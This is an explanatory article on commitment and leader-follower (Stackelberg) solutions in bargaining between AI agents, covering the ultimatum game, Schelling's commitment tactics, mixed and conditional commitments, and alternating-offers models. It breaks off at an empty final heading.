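# Commitment and leader-follower solutions in sequential bargaining between AI agents

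## What are commitment, leading and following in a bargain?

In game theory, a commitment is a binding limit that a party places on its own later choices, before the other side acts and where the other side can see it. Commitments matter in bargaining because two parties who both gain from a deal still have to settle how to divide the gains, and a party that cannot give way leaves the other to choose between its terms and no deal. The leader is the party that commits first, and the follower is the party that observes or predicts that commitment and responds to it. The idea goes back to the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 modelled two firms, one of which fixes its plans before the other. The idea now also applies to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as buying and selling for an owner.

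Suppose one such agent is selling a used bicycle for an owner who would rather keep it than take less than 40 dollars, and another is shopping for a buyer to whom the bicycle is worth 50. At any price in between, both the owner and the buyer gain. The surplus, meaning the total gain from an agreement compared with no agreement, is 10 dollars, and the price determines how the two sides divide it. At 41 dollars, for example, the seller's side gains 1 dollar and the buyer's side gains 9. If the sale falls through, neither side gains anything, so each has a disagreement payoff of zero. We can therefore treat the bargain as two software agents dividing 10 dollars, in whole dollars. Each agent cares only about its own share and knows that the same is true of the other.

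### The ultimatum game

The simplest procedure for dividing the money is the ultimatum game. One agent, the proposer, offers some part of the 10 dollars to the other, the responder. The responder either accepts or rejects the offer, and there is no second round. If it rejects, both agents get their disagreement payoffs.

Backward induction solves the game by reasoning from the last move to the first. The responder moves last. It accepts any offer of 1 dollar or more, because refusing would leave it with nothing. Accepting is its best response, the choice that gives a party its highest payoff given what the other side does. Only an offer of 0 leaves it indifferent between accepting and refusing. The proposer can work this out, so if it expects the responder to refuse 0, its best response is to offer 1 dollar and keep 9.

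In *Sequential games*, Collins finds two solutions to the whole-dollar game, because a responder offered zero gains nothing whether it accepts or refuses. The proposer offers 1 dollar if the responder would refuse zero, and 0 if the responder would accept it. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, shows that only the zero offer is a solution if the money is perfectly divisible. If the responder refused only zero, the proposer would have no best offer, since it could always keep more by halving any positive offer. The two solutions differ by at most a dollar. Suppose the responder refuses zero, so the split is 9 to 1.

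So far the responder has only chosen acts, accepting or refusing the offer in front of it. A policy is a complete rule for what an agent does in response to anything it may observe. The responder may see eleven different offers, from 0 to 10, and can accept or refuse each, so it has two possible acts at any moment but 2,048 possible policies. Two of these are "accept anything above zero" and "reject any offer below 5". If the proposer believed the responder would follow the second, its best response would be to offer 5. Offering 5 and rejecting anything lower form a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither side gains by changing its own alone.

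Backward induction still rules out this equilibrium, because a responder actually offered 1 would lose a dollar by keeping to the rule. The remaining equilibria are called "subgame perfect", meaning that each party's policy is a best response from every point in the game onward, including points that play never reaches.

People do not play this way. In the first experiment, which Osborne recounts, Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze had 42 economics students in Cologne divide sums of 4 to 10 Deutschmarks. Proposers demanded 65% of the money on average, and 69% in a second session a week later. Responders turned down almost a fifth of the offers, including one of 3 marks out of 7. Osborne gives two explanations that fit the evidence. People may care about equity as well as money, or they may carry over a rule of thumb from daily life, where refusing a stingy offer earns them a reputation that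 helps them later. On the second explanation, responders follow something like a policy, and proposers have good reason to fear it. The policy is not a simple threshold, because people accept 2 dollars far more often when they know that the rules bar the proposer from offering more, according to *Ultimatum Game*, an entry on the AI alignment research website Alignment Forum.

### Why fewer options can be worth more

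The self-interested responder ends up with 1 dollar because it is free to accept that offer and the proposer knows this. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) built a theory of bargaining tactics on this kind of observation, arguing that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

His example is a house worth 20,000 dollars to a buyer who would like to pay 16,000. The buyer achieves little by announcing that 16,000 is his limit if the seller knows he would pay 20,000. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit 5,000 dollars if he pays more than 16,000. Any higher price now costs him at least 21,000 for something worth 20,000. Once he shows the seller the bet, the seller can either take 16,000 or keep the house.

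*Applied game theory* (Osborne, 2017) has a smaller example, in which a challenger decides whether to enter a market served by an incumbent firm. If the challenger stays out, it gets 1 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, the incumbent can acquiesce, which gives the challenger 2 and the incumbent 1, or fight, which gives both 0. The incumbent would acquiesce after entry, so the challenger enters. If the incumbent could not acquiesce, entry would mean a fight, so the challenger would stay out and the incumbent would get 2 instead of 1. The incumbent gains from losing an option because the challenger acts on what it expects the incumbent to do. A lone decision maker never gains this way, leaving aside the effort of deciding.

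This point was new to the game theory of the 1950s, much of which assumed that parties could make binding agreements. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, notes that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who did much to build the later theory, credited Schelling with first pointing out how much depends on the ability to make firm commitments.

Three conditions have to hold for the tactic to work, and Schelling's cases show how each can fail.

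- The restriction has to bind. Had the house buyer staked only 1,000 dollars, a price of 18,500 would cost him 19,500 in all, still less than the house is worth to him, and the seller could hold out for it. Even the larger bet can come undone. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten otherwise to sell at 16,000, in which case the third party collects nothing.
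- The other side has to learn of it. A buyer who keeps his bet secret has given up his flexibility for nothing, and may lose the house to a seller who goes on asking 19,000.
- The other side has to learn of it in time to respond. Schelling imagines people who bargain by post, with offers that become binding on signature. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives, and then both are stuck with demands that do not fit together.

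According to Schelling, a successful commitment leaves the other side with the last opportunity to avoid a breakdown, and the other side knows it. He calls this the "last clear chance", a phrase from accident law.

In the ultimatum game, the proposer gets all of this automatically from the rules. It gets its 9 dollars because it cannot change its offer and the responder sees that offer before answering.

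### The order of moves and the order of commitment

It would be easy to conclude that whoever moves first leads, but the two can come apart in either direction.

A party that moves first does not lead if it can change its move after the other party has chosen. In Osborne's lectures, two firms choose their output one after the other, and moving first is normally an advantage. If the first firm can revise its output after the second has chosen, its opening choice has no effect. The second firm is then in effect the first mover, and the first firm does worse than if both had chosen simultaneously. An agent that announces "1 dollar, final offer" but can still raise the offer has the same problem.

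A party can also lead while moving second. The incumbent in the entry game moves second in both versions, and it does better in the version where it has only one possible reply. In *Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), Schelling (1980) distinguishes an ordinary commitment, which fixes what a party will do and so amounts to moving first, from a threat, which fixes how it will respond and helps only if the other side goes first. His earlier essay includes a game that one player wins regardless of who moves first. The other player can reverse the result only by committing to a conditional choice, such as "this if you do that, otherwise the other". In the 10-dollar game, a responder that has visibly bound itself to reject anything below 9 gets 9, although the proposer still makes the only offer.

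*Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) provides some experimental support for this. Each participant used a mouse or touchscreen to make a bar on a display as short as possible. The bar's height depended on the participant's action and on the hidden action of a machine, which had its own cost to reduce.

In one experiment, with 20 people, the machine kept adjusting its action towards its best response to the person's action. At the fastest rate of adjustment, play settled at the outcome that theory predicts when the person leads, which favoured the person. In another experiment, with 20 different people, the machine responded to the person's action using a fixed formula within each trial, and between trials it changed the formula in whichever direction improved its own result. Play moved to the machine's optimum,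 which left the person worse off, even though people still responded well to the situation they faced.

The machine reacted to the person in both experiments, but it led only in the one where it kept to a rule instead of doing what was best for it at each moment. The participants had to discover the rule from its effects over repeated trials, and they were not dividing money, so the result is better evidence for the general point about policies than for any prediction about a single bargain.

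### Best act now, or best policy in advance

Whether an agent needs an outside device, such as a bet, to hold to its policy depends on how it makes decisions. A causal decision maker chooses the act with the best consequences from now on. It accepts an offer of 1 dollar because refusing cannot change the offer. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen in advance, even when a different act looks better now. The Alignment Forum's entry on updateless decision theory, which credits the idea to Wei Dai, defines the best policy as the mapping from observations to actions that is best according to the beliefs the agent held before observing anything. If the proposer bases its offer on a forecast of the responder's policy, a policy of rejecting low offers would have brought a better offer, so the updateless responder rejects the dollar. If the proposer would have offered 1 dollar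 regardless, refusing gains nothing, so the updateless responder accepts.

Causal and updateless agents both see the value of committing in advance. In *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game*, a causal reasoner named Becky should accept 1 cent out of 100 dollars once Adam has offered it. But if she can commit before he makes an offer, she should promise to pay a friend 10,000 dollars if she ever accepts less than 99.99. An updateless agent doesn't need such a promise to hold out. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes updateless choice as keeping all the commitments one would have wanted to make.

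Critics think an agent can lose too much by sticking to the policy that was best in advance. The same essay retells a case from the philosopher Will MacAskill, in which a nearly infallible predictor has left a visible bomb in one of two boxes because it forecast that the agent would take the other, which brings a minor nuisance. That policy still has the agent take the box with the bomb, advice that the decision theorist Wolfgang Schwarz calls "insane". Others hold that the two theories are compatible because one answers a question about policies and the other a question about acts. *Coherent Care* argues against this view. A bargainer does not need to settle the dispute, but it does need to know which kind of agent it faces, because the smallest offer that will succeed may differ between them.

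### Why software makes this pressing

People and governments find the three conditions hard to meet. Schelling remarked that they have no simple, universal way to commit themselves, and that most of the available devices are ambiguous or unsure. He listed one device that software can come close to, a bargaining agent whose instructions are visible to the other side and difficult or impossible to change. An owner can freeze a program's policy and let the other side read it. Anyone with a copy can also test it in advance on an offer of 1 dollar, then 2, and so on. If a responder always gives the same answer to the same offer, eleven runs reveal its entire policy. Language models are harder to predict because their answers may vary between runs and their inner workings are hard to read. An owner can also send copies of one agent into thousands of negotiations, so whatever one counterpart learns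 about its policy is useful to all the others.

In *Game theory on the blockchain*, Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021) study games in which players can bind themselves this easily, using smart contracts. These are programs on a public ledger that anyone can inspect and that can act for a player for the rest of a game. In their model, deploying a contract removes branches from the player's own part of the game tree, much as Osborne deletes the option to acquiesce. This can make a threat credible even if the player would otherwise have no reason to carry it out. Being able to deploy first is never a disadvantage, because a player can always deploy a contract that restricts nothing. If the second player also has a contract, the first player's contract can depend on it and punish the second player for choosing one the first player does not want. All of this assumes that code executes exactly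 as written, a much stronger guarantee than a written instruction to a language model provides.

Simulating an agent in advance may also change what the agent itself should do. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) start from Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box according to its forecast of the agent's choice, and observe that the agent should perhaps give some probability to being the predictor's simulation. The same reasoning applies to the 10 dollars. Suppose a causal responder sees an offer of 1 dollar, thinks it is equally likely to be the real agent or a simulated copy, and cares about the real agent's money in either case. Suppose also that refusing in the simulation would raise the real offer from 1 dollar to 5, which the real agent would accept. Refusing is then worth 2.50 dollars on average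 and accepting is worth 1, so the causal responder refuses, as an updateless one would.

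## How much is it worth to commit first?

A commitment is worth the difference between the leader's payoff with it and without it. That difference depends on how the follower responds, and the usual assumption is that the follower chooses a best response. Under this assumption, the leader's best commitment and the follower's response to it form a Stackelberg equilibrium. To find it, the leader works out the follower's best response to each available commitment, then picks the commitment that gives the leader the highest payoff given that response.

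### When the follower is indifferent

This definition is incomplete if the follower has more than one best response to x, because the leader's payoff may depend on which one the follower chooses. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the two standard ways to complete the definition. In what follows, u(x, y) is the leader's payoff when it commits to x and the follower responds with y, and BR(x) is the set of the follower's best responses to x.

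- In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. The leader chooses x to maximise the highest value of u(x, y) among the y in BR(x).
- In a weak Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower breaks ties against the leader. The leader chooses x to maximise the lowest value of u(x, y) among the y in BR(x).

In the 10-dollar ultimatum game, the proposer keeps all 10 dollars in the strong equilibrium and 9 in the weak one. The responder's payoff differs by the same dollar if it instead commits first to a minimum it will accept. With a minimum of 10, the proposer gets nothing whether or not it pays, so the responder gets 10 in the strong equilibrium. In the weak one, the responder has to settle for a minimum of 9.

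The two equilibria are only a dollar apart, but a leader that relies on the wrong one can lose much more. If a responder insists on 10 and the proposer has no reason to agree, the responder gets nothing, when it could have had 9. *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games* (2018) warns that a leader who wrongly expects favourable tie-breaking can lose an arbitrarily large amount, and suggests considering both the most and least favourable tie-breaking when choosing a commitment.

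The weak version's problem is that it may not exist. In an example from Columbia University's *lecture note 16 stackelberg games*, an inspector has to inspect with a probability above 1/10 to make honesty the other side's only best response. The inspector can always do better by choosing a slightly lower probability that is still above 1/10, so there is no best choice. This matters little in practice, since the inspector can choose a probability just above 1/10 and lose almost nothing. Theorists often use the strong version because a leader can usually get very close to the strong payoff by making the follower slightly prefer the response the leader wants. Bargaining in whole dollars is an exception because the smallest amount the leader can add to an offer is a dollar.

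### A game in which commitment pays

Suppose the leader chooses a row and the follower chooses a column. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If neither side can commit, the leader plays Top, which gives it a higher payoff than Bottom in either column. The follower can predict this, so it plays Left, which gives it 1 instead of 0. Top and Left is the only Nash equilibrium, and the leader gets 2.

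If the leader commits to Bottom, the follower's best response is Right, and the leader gets 3. Just announcing Bottom would not be enough. Once the follower had chosen Right, the leader would want to switch to Top and get 4, so the follower would expect the switch and play Left. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) makes this point about announcements using the same game with the leader's payoffs all lowered by 1.

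The leader can do even better with a mixed strategy, choosing at random with fixed probabilities. If it commits to playing Top with probability p, the follower expects p from Left and 1 − p from Right, so Right is a best response as long as p is no more than 1/2. When the follower plays Right, the leader's average payoff is 4p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + p. The leader therefore wants the highest p at which Right is still a best response, which is 1/2 and gives it 3.5.

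If the leader plays Top exactly half the time, the follower is indifferent between Left and Right. The leader's payoff is 3.5 in the strong equilibrium, which assumes the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favor by choosing Right. If the follower chose Left instead, the leader would average only 1.5. The leader can make Right strictly better for the follower by playing Top 49% of the time, and still average 3.49.

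Commitment is therefore worth 1.5 to this leader. A deterministic commitment to Bottom already gains 1 of that, so Garrido-Merchán, who works through the same matrix, is mistaken in writing that a leader restricted to deterministic policies gains nothing. The follower gets 1 both in the Nash equilibrium and when the leader commits to Bottom, but only 0.5 when the leader commits to the even mixture.

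The mixture works only if the follower knows the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. If it saw each outcome before choosing, it would play Left after Top and Right after Bottom, and the leader would average 2.5, less than it gets by always playing Bottom. If the follower knew nothing about the commitment, it would expect Top and play Left. The leader would then average 1.5 from the even mixture, less than the 2 it gets without any commitment.

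Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, observe that followers can sometimes see a leader's long-run behaviour but not its choice on a given day. Someone planning an attack may learn how often guards patrol each gate without knowing where they will be tomorrow. Security agencies have used this idea, including at Los Angeles airport and in the United States Coast Guard. A software agent could do something similar by publishing the code that sets its probabilities and keeping the random draw private.

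### Can leading make a party worse off?

Committing first can hurt the leader if it has to commit to a single action. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The leader wins a dollar from the follower if the coins match and pays the follower a dollar if they differ. In the Nash equilibrium, both choose heads or tails with equal probability, and each breaks even on average. If the leader commits to heads, the follower shows tails and the leader loses a dollar every time.

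The leader loses nothing by committing to toss the coin fairly, because the follower can't exploit it. More generally, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that in two-player games, a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous-move game, provided the follower doesn't break ties against the leader.

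If the leader commits to its part of any Nash equilibrium, the follower's part is still a best response, because the follower faces the same strategy as before. The leader gets its equilibrium payoff if the follower plays that response, and at least that much if the follower has other best responses and breaks ties in the leader's favour. The leader may also have a better commitment available, as it does in the game above.

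How the follower breaks ties matters when the leader cannot remove them by adjusting its commitment slightly. The leader then has a range of possible equilibrium payoffs. According to *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016), von Stengel and Zamir showed that the lowest payoff in this range is at least the leader's lowest Nash payoff, and the highest is at least its highest Nash payoff. The leader can still get less than it would in a particular Nash equilibrium. For instance, if the follower's payoff is the same in every outcome, no commitment gives it a reason to prefer one response over another, and it may choose one that hurts the leader.

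Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, meaning that one side's gain is always the other's loss. In these games, the best mixed commitment neither helps nor hurts the leader. Conitzer points out that this amounts to John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. If two agents dividing 10 dollars fail to agree, both get nothing, so their game is not zero-sum, even though in any agreement a dollar more for one is a dollar less for the other. This gives the leader its advantage, because the follower can resist only by giving up its own share as well.

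### Finding the best commitment

The leader has infinitely many possible mixtures, so it can't try them all. Even a coarse search soon becomes unmanageable, since ten actions with probabilities in steps of one percentage point give more than 4 trillion mixtures.

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a much faster method in 2006. For each of the follower's actions, the leader calculates the most it could get if it had to make that action a best response, and then takes the best result. Each calculation is a linear program, a problem of maximising a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums, which computers solve quickly. The constraints require the leader's probabilities to add up to 1 and the chosen action to give the follower at least as much as any other.

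The worked game needs two programs, one for each follower response. For Left to be a best response, p must be at least 1/2. The leader's payoff is then 2p + (1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 2 at p = 1. For Right to be a best response, p must be at most 1/2, and the leader's highest payoff is 3.5. This is the larger of the two, so the leader chooses the second program's solution. The method runs in polynomial time in the size of the game. Conitzer contrasts this with finding a Nash equilibrium, for which no polynomial-time method was known. With a single follower, the pessimistic version also takes polynomial time, although *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games* describes it as much more involved.

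The problem becomes hard when the leader does not know which kind of follower it faces. In a sale, the buyer usually knows its own limit and the seller does not. The leader must choose one commitment for every possible kind of follower, and each kind may respond differently. With 20 kinds and two actions each, there are over a million combinations of responses, and the simple method would have to solve a separate program for each. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that the problem is NP-hard for leaders who can also promise payments, so probably no method solves every case quickly. If only the leader has private information, the best mixed commitment is easy to compute, but the best pure one is hard. Finding the best commitment is also NP-hard in games that unfold over several moves with hidden information and chance events, and real negotiations often have both.

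Learning programs with very many possible policies search for good commitments by gradual adjustment instead. Garrido-Merchán describes this as two nested loops. The inner loop trains the follower until it responds well to the leader's current policy, and the outer loop then adjusts the leader's policy. This adjustment accounts for both the direct effect of changing the policy and the indirect effect through the follower's changed response. A party that moves simultaneously with its opponent considers only the direct effect.

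Suppose two firms choose how much to produce, the price is 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. If they choose simultaneously, each produces 4 and earns 16. At that point, neither firm can gain by producing slightly more if the other's output stays fixed. But if one firm leads, the follower cuts its output by half a unit for every unit the leader adds, so the price falls by only half as much. The leader therefore gains by expanding until its output reaches 6. The follower produces 3, and the leader earns 18 to the follower's 9.

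### Committing to a response

So far the leader has committed to an action or a mixture of actions that stays the same whatever the follower does. If the leader acts after the follower, it can instead commit to a policy that sets its action for each choice the follower might make. Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn (*Reverse Stackelberg games, Part I*, 2012) call this a reverse Stackelberg game and mention road tolls and electricity pricing as uses. For instance, a road authority can publish a charge for every route before drivers choose one.

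How much the leader can gain this way depends on the follower's security level, the highest payoff the follower can guarantee itself however the leader responds. Averboukh (2014), in *Inverse Stackelberg Solutions for Games with Many Followers*, proves that with one follower the leader can bring about any outcome that gives the follower at least this much. To do so, the leader promises to play its part in that outcome if the follower does the same, and to respond to anything else with whatever hurts the follower most.

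In the worked game, the follower's security level is 0, because the leader can hold the follower to 0 in either column. The leader can therefore aim for the cell where it gets 4 by committing to play Top if the follower plays Right and Bottom if the follower plays Left. The follower gets 0 either way, so the leader is again relying on the follower to break a tie in its favour. If the leader instead commits to answering Right with Top 99% of the time and Bottom the other 1%, the follower strictly prefers Right and the leader averages 3.99.

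In the ultimatum game, a responder that commits to a minimum acceptable offer is a reverse Stackelberg leader. Because the responder can refuse every offer, the proposer's security level is 0, so the responder can take almost everything.

Averboukh also shows that the best policy of this kind is never worse for the leader than the best commitment to a single action, if ties go the leader's way in both cases. In one of his examples, each side picks a number between −1 and 1. The leader's payoff is its own number minus the follower's, and the follower's payoff is the sum of the two numbers. The follower always gains from a higher number, so an ordinary leader can expect it to pick 1. The leader does best by also picking 1, which gives the leader 0 and the follower 2. A reverse Stackelberg leader promises to pick 1 if the follower picks −1, and to pick −1 otherwise. The follower can then get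 at most 0, and if it picks −1, the leader gets 2. The payoffs add up to 2 in both cases, so the policy shifts the follower's entire payoff to the leader.

These calculations assume that the leader knows the follower's payoffs and would carry out its punishments, even when doing so lowers its own payoff. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) drops the first assumption and studies leaders who have to learn how followers respond.

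### Signals and promised payments

A leader can also commit to giving advice. *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, by Conitzer and Korzhyk, analyses a scheme in which the leader publishes probabilities for pairs of actions, one action for each side. The leader draws a pair at random from these probabilities, tells the follower only the follower's action, and plays the other action itself. The probabilities must make taking the advice the follower's best choice.

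Advice does not help the leader in the worked game. The follower will follow the advice "play Right" only if, given that advice, Bottom is at least as likely as Top, so the leader averages at most 3.5 in those cases. When the leader advises Left, it gets at most 2. Conitzer and Korzhyk prove that a leader with one follower never gains by sending signals such as this advice. With two or more followers, signals can raise the leader's payoff because they let it coordinate the followers' actions. *Signaling in Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, by Xu, Freeman and colleagues, extends the method to games in which one side has private information.

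The same analysis strengthens von Stengel and Zamir's result by showing that a leader can do at least as well as in any correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, a neutral source recommends an action to each side, and neither side gains by ignoring its recommendation. A leader that has committed to its own action in each pair of recommendations only has to make sure that the follower wants to comply, so it faces fewer constraints than the neutral source does.

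A leader can also promise to pay the follower if a certain outcome occurs. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give a game in which the leader needs to combine such a promise with a mixed strategy. Each cell again gives the leader's payoff first.

| | Leader plays Top | Leader plays Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Follower plays Left | −1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Follower plays Middle | −1, −2 | 0, 2 |
| Follower plays Right | −1, 0 | 0, 1 |

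Without commitment, the leader plays Bottom, the follower plays Middle, and the leader gets 0. The leader would like the follower to play Left. A mixture alone can't achieve this at a profit, because Right gives the follower a higher payoff than Left whenever there is any chance that the leader plays Bottom. A payment alone can't either, because a leader that always plays Bottom has to pay 2 to make Left as good as Middle for the follower, which is all the leader would gain from the switch to Left.

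Suppose the leader instead plays Top a third of the time and promises to pay the follower 1 if the outcome is Bottom and Left. Sometimes playing Top makes Middle less attractive, and the payment makes up for what the follower loses by not playing Right. All three choices now give the follower 2/3 on average. If the follower chooses Left, the leader gets 1/3 after paying, and a slightly larger payment would make Left the follower's only best response.

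Promising payments does not always help the leader. In the earlier two-by-two game, the leader could play Top more than half the time and pay the follower to stick with Right. Each extra percentage point on Top would earn the leader 0.01 but cost it 0.02 in payments, so it does better by mixing evenly and promising nothing.

If there is one follower and the leader knows its payoffs, a computer can quickly find the leader's best combination of strategy and payments. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that the problem is NP-hard with two followers who respond simultaneously, even if the leader has only one action and chooses only the payments. If the leader can also send signals that depend on its own action, a computer can again solve the problem quickly, for any number of followers.

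### Which side should lead?

In the 10-dollar game, changing the leader reverses the split. (When the parties make offers in turn, losses from delay matter too.) But the players need not benefit equally from leading. In the two-by-two game above, the column player gains nothing by leading, because the row player will choose Top regardless, and the outcome is again the Nash equilibrium.

In other games, both sides prefer the same leader. *Rethinking Priority Scheduling for Sequential Multi-Agent Decision Making in Stackelberg Games* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this example, with the row player's payoff first.

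| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 40, 40 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 80, 0 | 20, 20 |

If the row player leads, it commits to Top, the column player responds with Left, and both get 40. If the column player leads, the row player will respond with Bottom, which is better for the row player in both columns. The column player therefore commits to Right, and both get 20.

This agreement disappears if the leader can use a mixed strategy. The row player then needs to play Top only a third of the time to keep Left a best response. The row player averages about 67 and the column player about 13, which is less than the 20 the column player would get by leading. A follower may therefore have good reason to resist commitment to a mixed strategy even if it would welcome commitment to a pure one.

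The order of commitment can also affect the total the two sides have to divide. In *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026), an informed party advises a decision maker, as a shopkeeper who knows whether a product is sound might advise a customer. Before the shopkeeper learns the product's condition, either side may promise payments, such as a refund from the shopkeeper or a tip from the customer. If the adviser commits first, their total is always at least what the best uninformed decision would give them, but they may be unable to reach the highest possible total. If the decision maker commits first, some equilibrium always gives the highest possible total, but others may be worse than any equilibrium without payments. If both commit simultaneously, neither guarantee holds, and their total can be lower than in every equilibrium without payments.

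## How does commitment change the split in sequential bargaining?

A committed responder can still take 9 dollars in the 10-dollar ultimatum game when the proposer is able to fix a minimum of its own at the same moment. Suppose both agents fix minimums, each then sees the other's, and the proposer makes its single offer. A minimum of 5 does not help the proposer. If the responder has fixed 4, the proposer could have offered 4 and kept 6 without committing. If the responder has fixed 7, no offer satisfies both minimums, and the proposer loses the 3 dollars it could have kept. A responder that works this out expects the proposer not to commit, so it fixes 9.

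This argument has a gap. A proposer certain that the responder will fix 5 loses nothing by also fixing 5, and the responder can then get at most 5. Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, close the gap by adding a small cost of committing that rises with the share claimed. The proposer then strictly prefers not to commit. Miettinen and Perea prove that the responder takes everything except the smallest amount the proposer would accept.

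### Alternating offers without commitment

A single offer is an extreme case. In most negotiations, a party that rejects an offer can make a counteroffer, and both sides lose by waiting. Economists measure this loss with a discount factor, the value now of a dollar that arrives one round later. A party with a discount factor of 0.9 values 10 dollars in the next round at 9 dollars now.

In 1982, Ariel Rubinstein solved the game with no deadline. The parties have discount factors d1 and d2, and party 1 makes the first offer. Suppose party 1 keeps a share x of the surplus whenever it proposes, and party 2 keeps a share y whenever it proposes.

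- If party 2 rejects an offer, it proposes next and keeps y, which is worth d2 × y to it now. Party 1 therefore offers exactly that, so 1 − x = d2 × y.
- By the same reasoning, party 2 offers party 1 exactly what waiting is worth, so 1 − y = d1 × x.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x = 1 − d2(1 − d1x), and therefore

x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1d2).

If both discount factors are 0.9, party 1 gets 0.1/0.19, or about 0.526 of the surplus, and party 2 gets 0.474. They agree immediately, so they lose nothing to delay.

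This derivation assumes that each party makes the same offer every time, but the result holds without that assumption. Let d be the common discount factor, and let M and m be the most and the least a proposer can get in any subgame perfect equilibrium. The responder can get at least dm by waiting, so M is at most 1 − dm. The responder will accept anything above dM, so m is at least 1 − dM. These bounds imply that M is at most 1/(1 + d) and m is at least 1/(1 + d). Since m cannot exceed M, both equal 1/(1 + d) and the split is unique.

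Patience can matter more than making the first offer. If party 1 has a discount factor of 0.9 and party 2 has 0.8, party 1 gets 71% of the surplus by proposing first. If party 2, the less patient party, proposes first instead, it gets only 36%.

A deadline makes the last offer an ultimatum. Suppose party 1 proposes first and both discount factors are 0.9. With one round, party 1 keeps the whole surplus. With two rounds, party 2 can wait and take the whole surplus in the second, which is worth 0.9 to it in the first, so party 1 keeps only 0.1. With three rounds, party 1 keeps 0.91. As the number of rounds grows, party 1's share fluctuates less and converges to 0.526.

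### How commitment reverses the advantage

Miettinen and Perea let both parties fix a minimum before every round. Each minimum binds for that round only, as when an owner gives a negotiator fresh instructions before each meeting.

The proposer again has no reason to commit. The responder raises its minimum until the proposer is only just willing to meet it. If the proposer waits instead, it becomes the responder and gets the responder's larger share, discounted by a factor d. Ignoring the cost of committing, the proposer's share p must therefore equal d(1 − p), which gives p = d/(1 + d). With d = 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.474 and the responder 0.526, the reverse of Rubinstein's split.

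Suppose committing costs 5% of the share claimed. The proposer then gets 0.461 and the responder gets 0.539, from which it pays a cost of 0.027. The cost raises the responder's share because a proposer that waited would have to pay it in the next round. Agreement is still immediate, so commitment redistributes the surplus and wastes only the 0.027. If the parties can commit only in the first round, the responder gets even more, 0.574, because a proposer that waits becomes an ordinary responder in Rubinstein's game and so will settle for less.

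The proof requires the cost of committing to the whole surplus to be smaller than the loss from one round's delay. If offers follow each other quickly and the discount factor is 0.99, committing must cost less than 1% of the share claimed. The gain is also small in that case, since the reversal moves only half a percent of the surplus. The parties must also know who will make the next offer. If each had some chance of being the responder, both would have a reason to commit.

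### When both sides know the cost of backing down

A party in this model cannot go below its minimum until the round is over, but real commitments can usually be broken for a penalty. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, observe that when both sides know this penalty in advance, commitment typically changes only the split. Each side can work out whether the other would back down, so neither makes a demand that leads to deadlock. Chlaß and Miettinen give Abhinay Muthoo's models of the 1990s as examples.

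Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, models bargaining with no fixed proposer and known costs of conceding. In each round, both parties demand a share. If the demands are incompatible, each party either sticks to its own demand or accepts what the other has left for it. If both stick, they start again in the next round. In the simplest version, accepting costs a party k dollars for every dollar it concedes, and k may differ between the parties.

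A party that demands too much hurts itself, because the other party then gains nothing by backing down and is in effect committed to its own demand. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, both parties have a k of 1, and party 1 demands all $10 while party 2 asks for $0.20. Party 2 will not back down, because it would get nothing and pay a cost of $0.20. If party 1 backs down, it gets $9.80 minus a cost of $0.20, or $9.60. Waiting would bring it at most $9, so party 1 backs down.

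Dutta works out the possible splits for parties who know each other well enough to avoid pointless delay. The ratio of party 2's share to party 1's lies between

r × k2/(1 + k1) and r × (1 + k2)/k1, where r = (1 − d1)/(1 − d2).

If the parties are equally patient, each gets between a third and two thirds of the surplus when both costs are 1, and between 48% and 52% when both are 10. As the costs rise further, the range shrinks to a single split. In that limit, a party whose cost per dollar is twice the other's gets two thirds, which supports Schelling's point that weakness can be a strength.

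This single split is the Kalai solution, which gives the parties the highest possible payoffs in a fixed ratio set by the costs and discount factors. Muthoo's work points instead to the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' payoffs, sometimes with different weights. The difference matters when money is worth more to a party that has little of it. Suppose one party values every dollar equally, while the other's payoff from a share s is 2s − s². If their costs and patience are equal, the Kalai solution gives the first party 62% of the money, and the unweighted Nash solution gives it 58%.

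Strangers may do worse, since Dutta also finds equilibria in which the parties open with extreme demands and soften them round by round before agreeing. With discount factors of 0.9 and costs of 1 for backing down, they can waste up to three rounds, which destroys 27% of the surplus. With costs of 10, they can waste 17 rounds and 83% of the surplus. High costs of backing down therefore leave little doubt about the split but allow much longer delays.

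### When a commitment may fail, or may last

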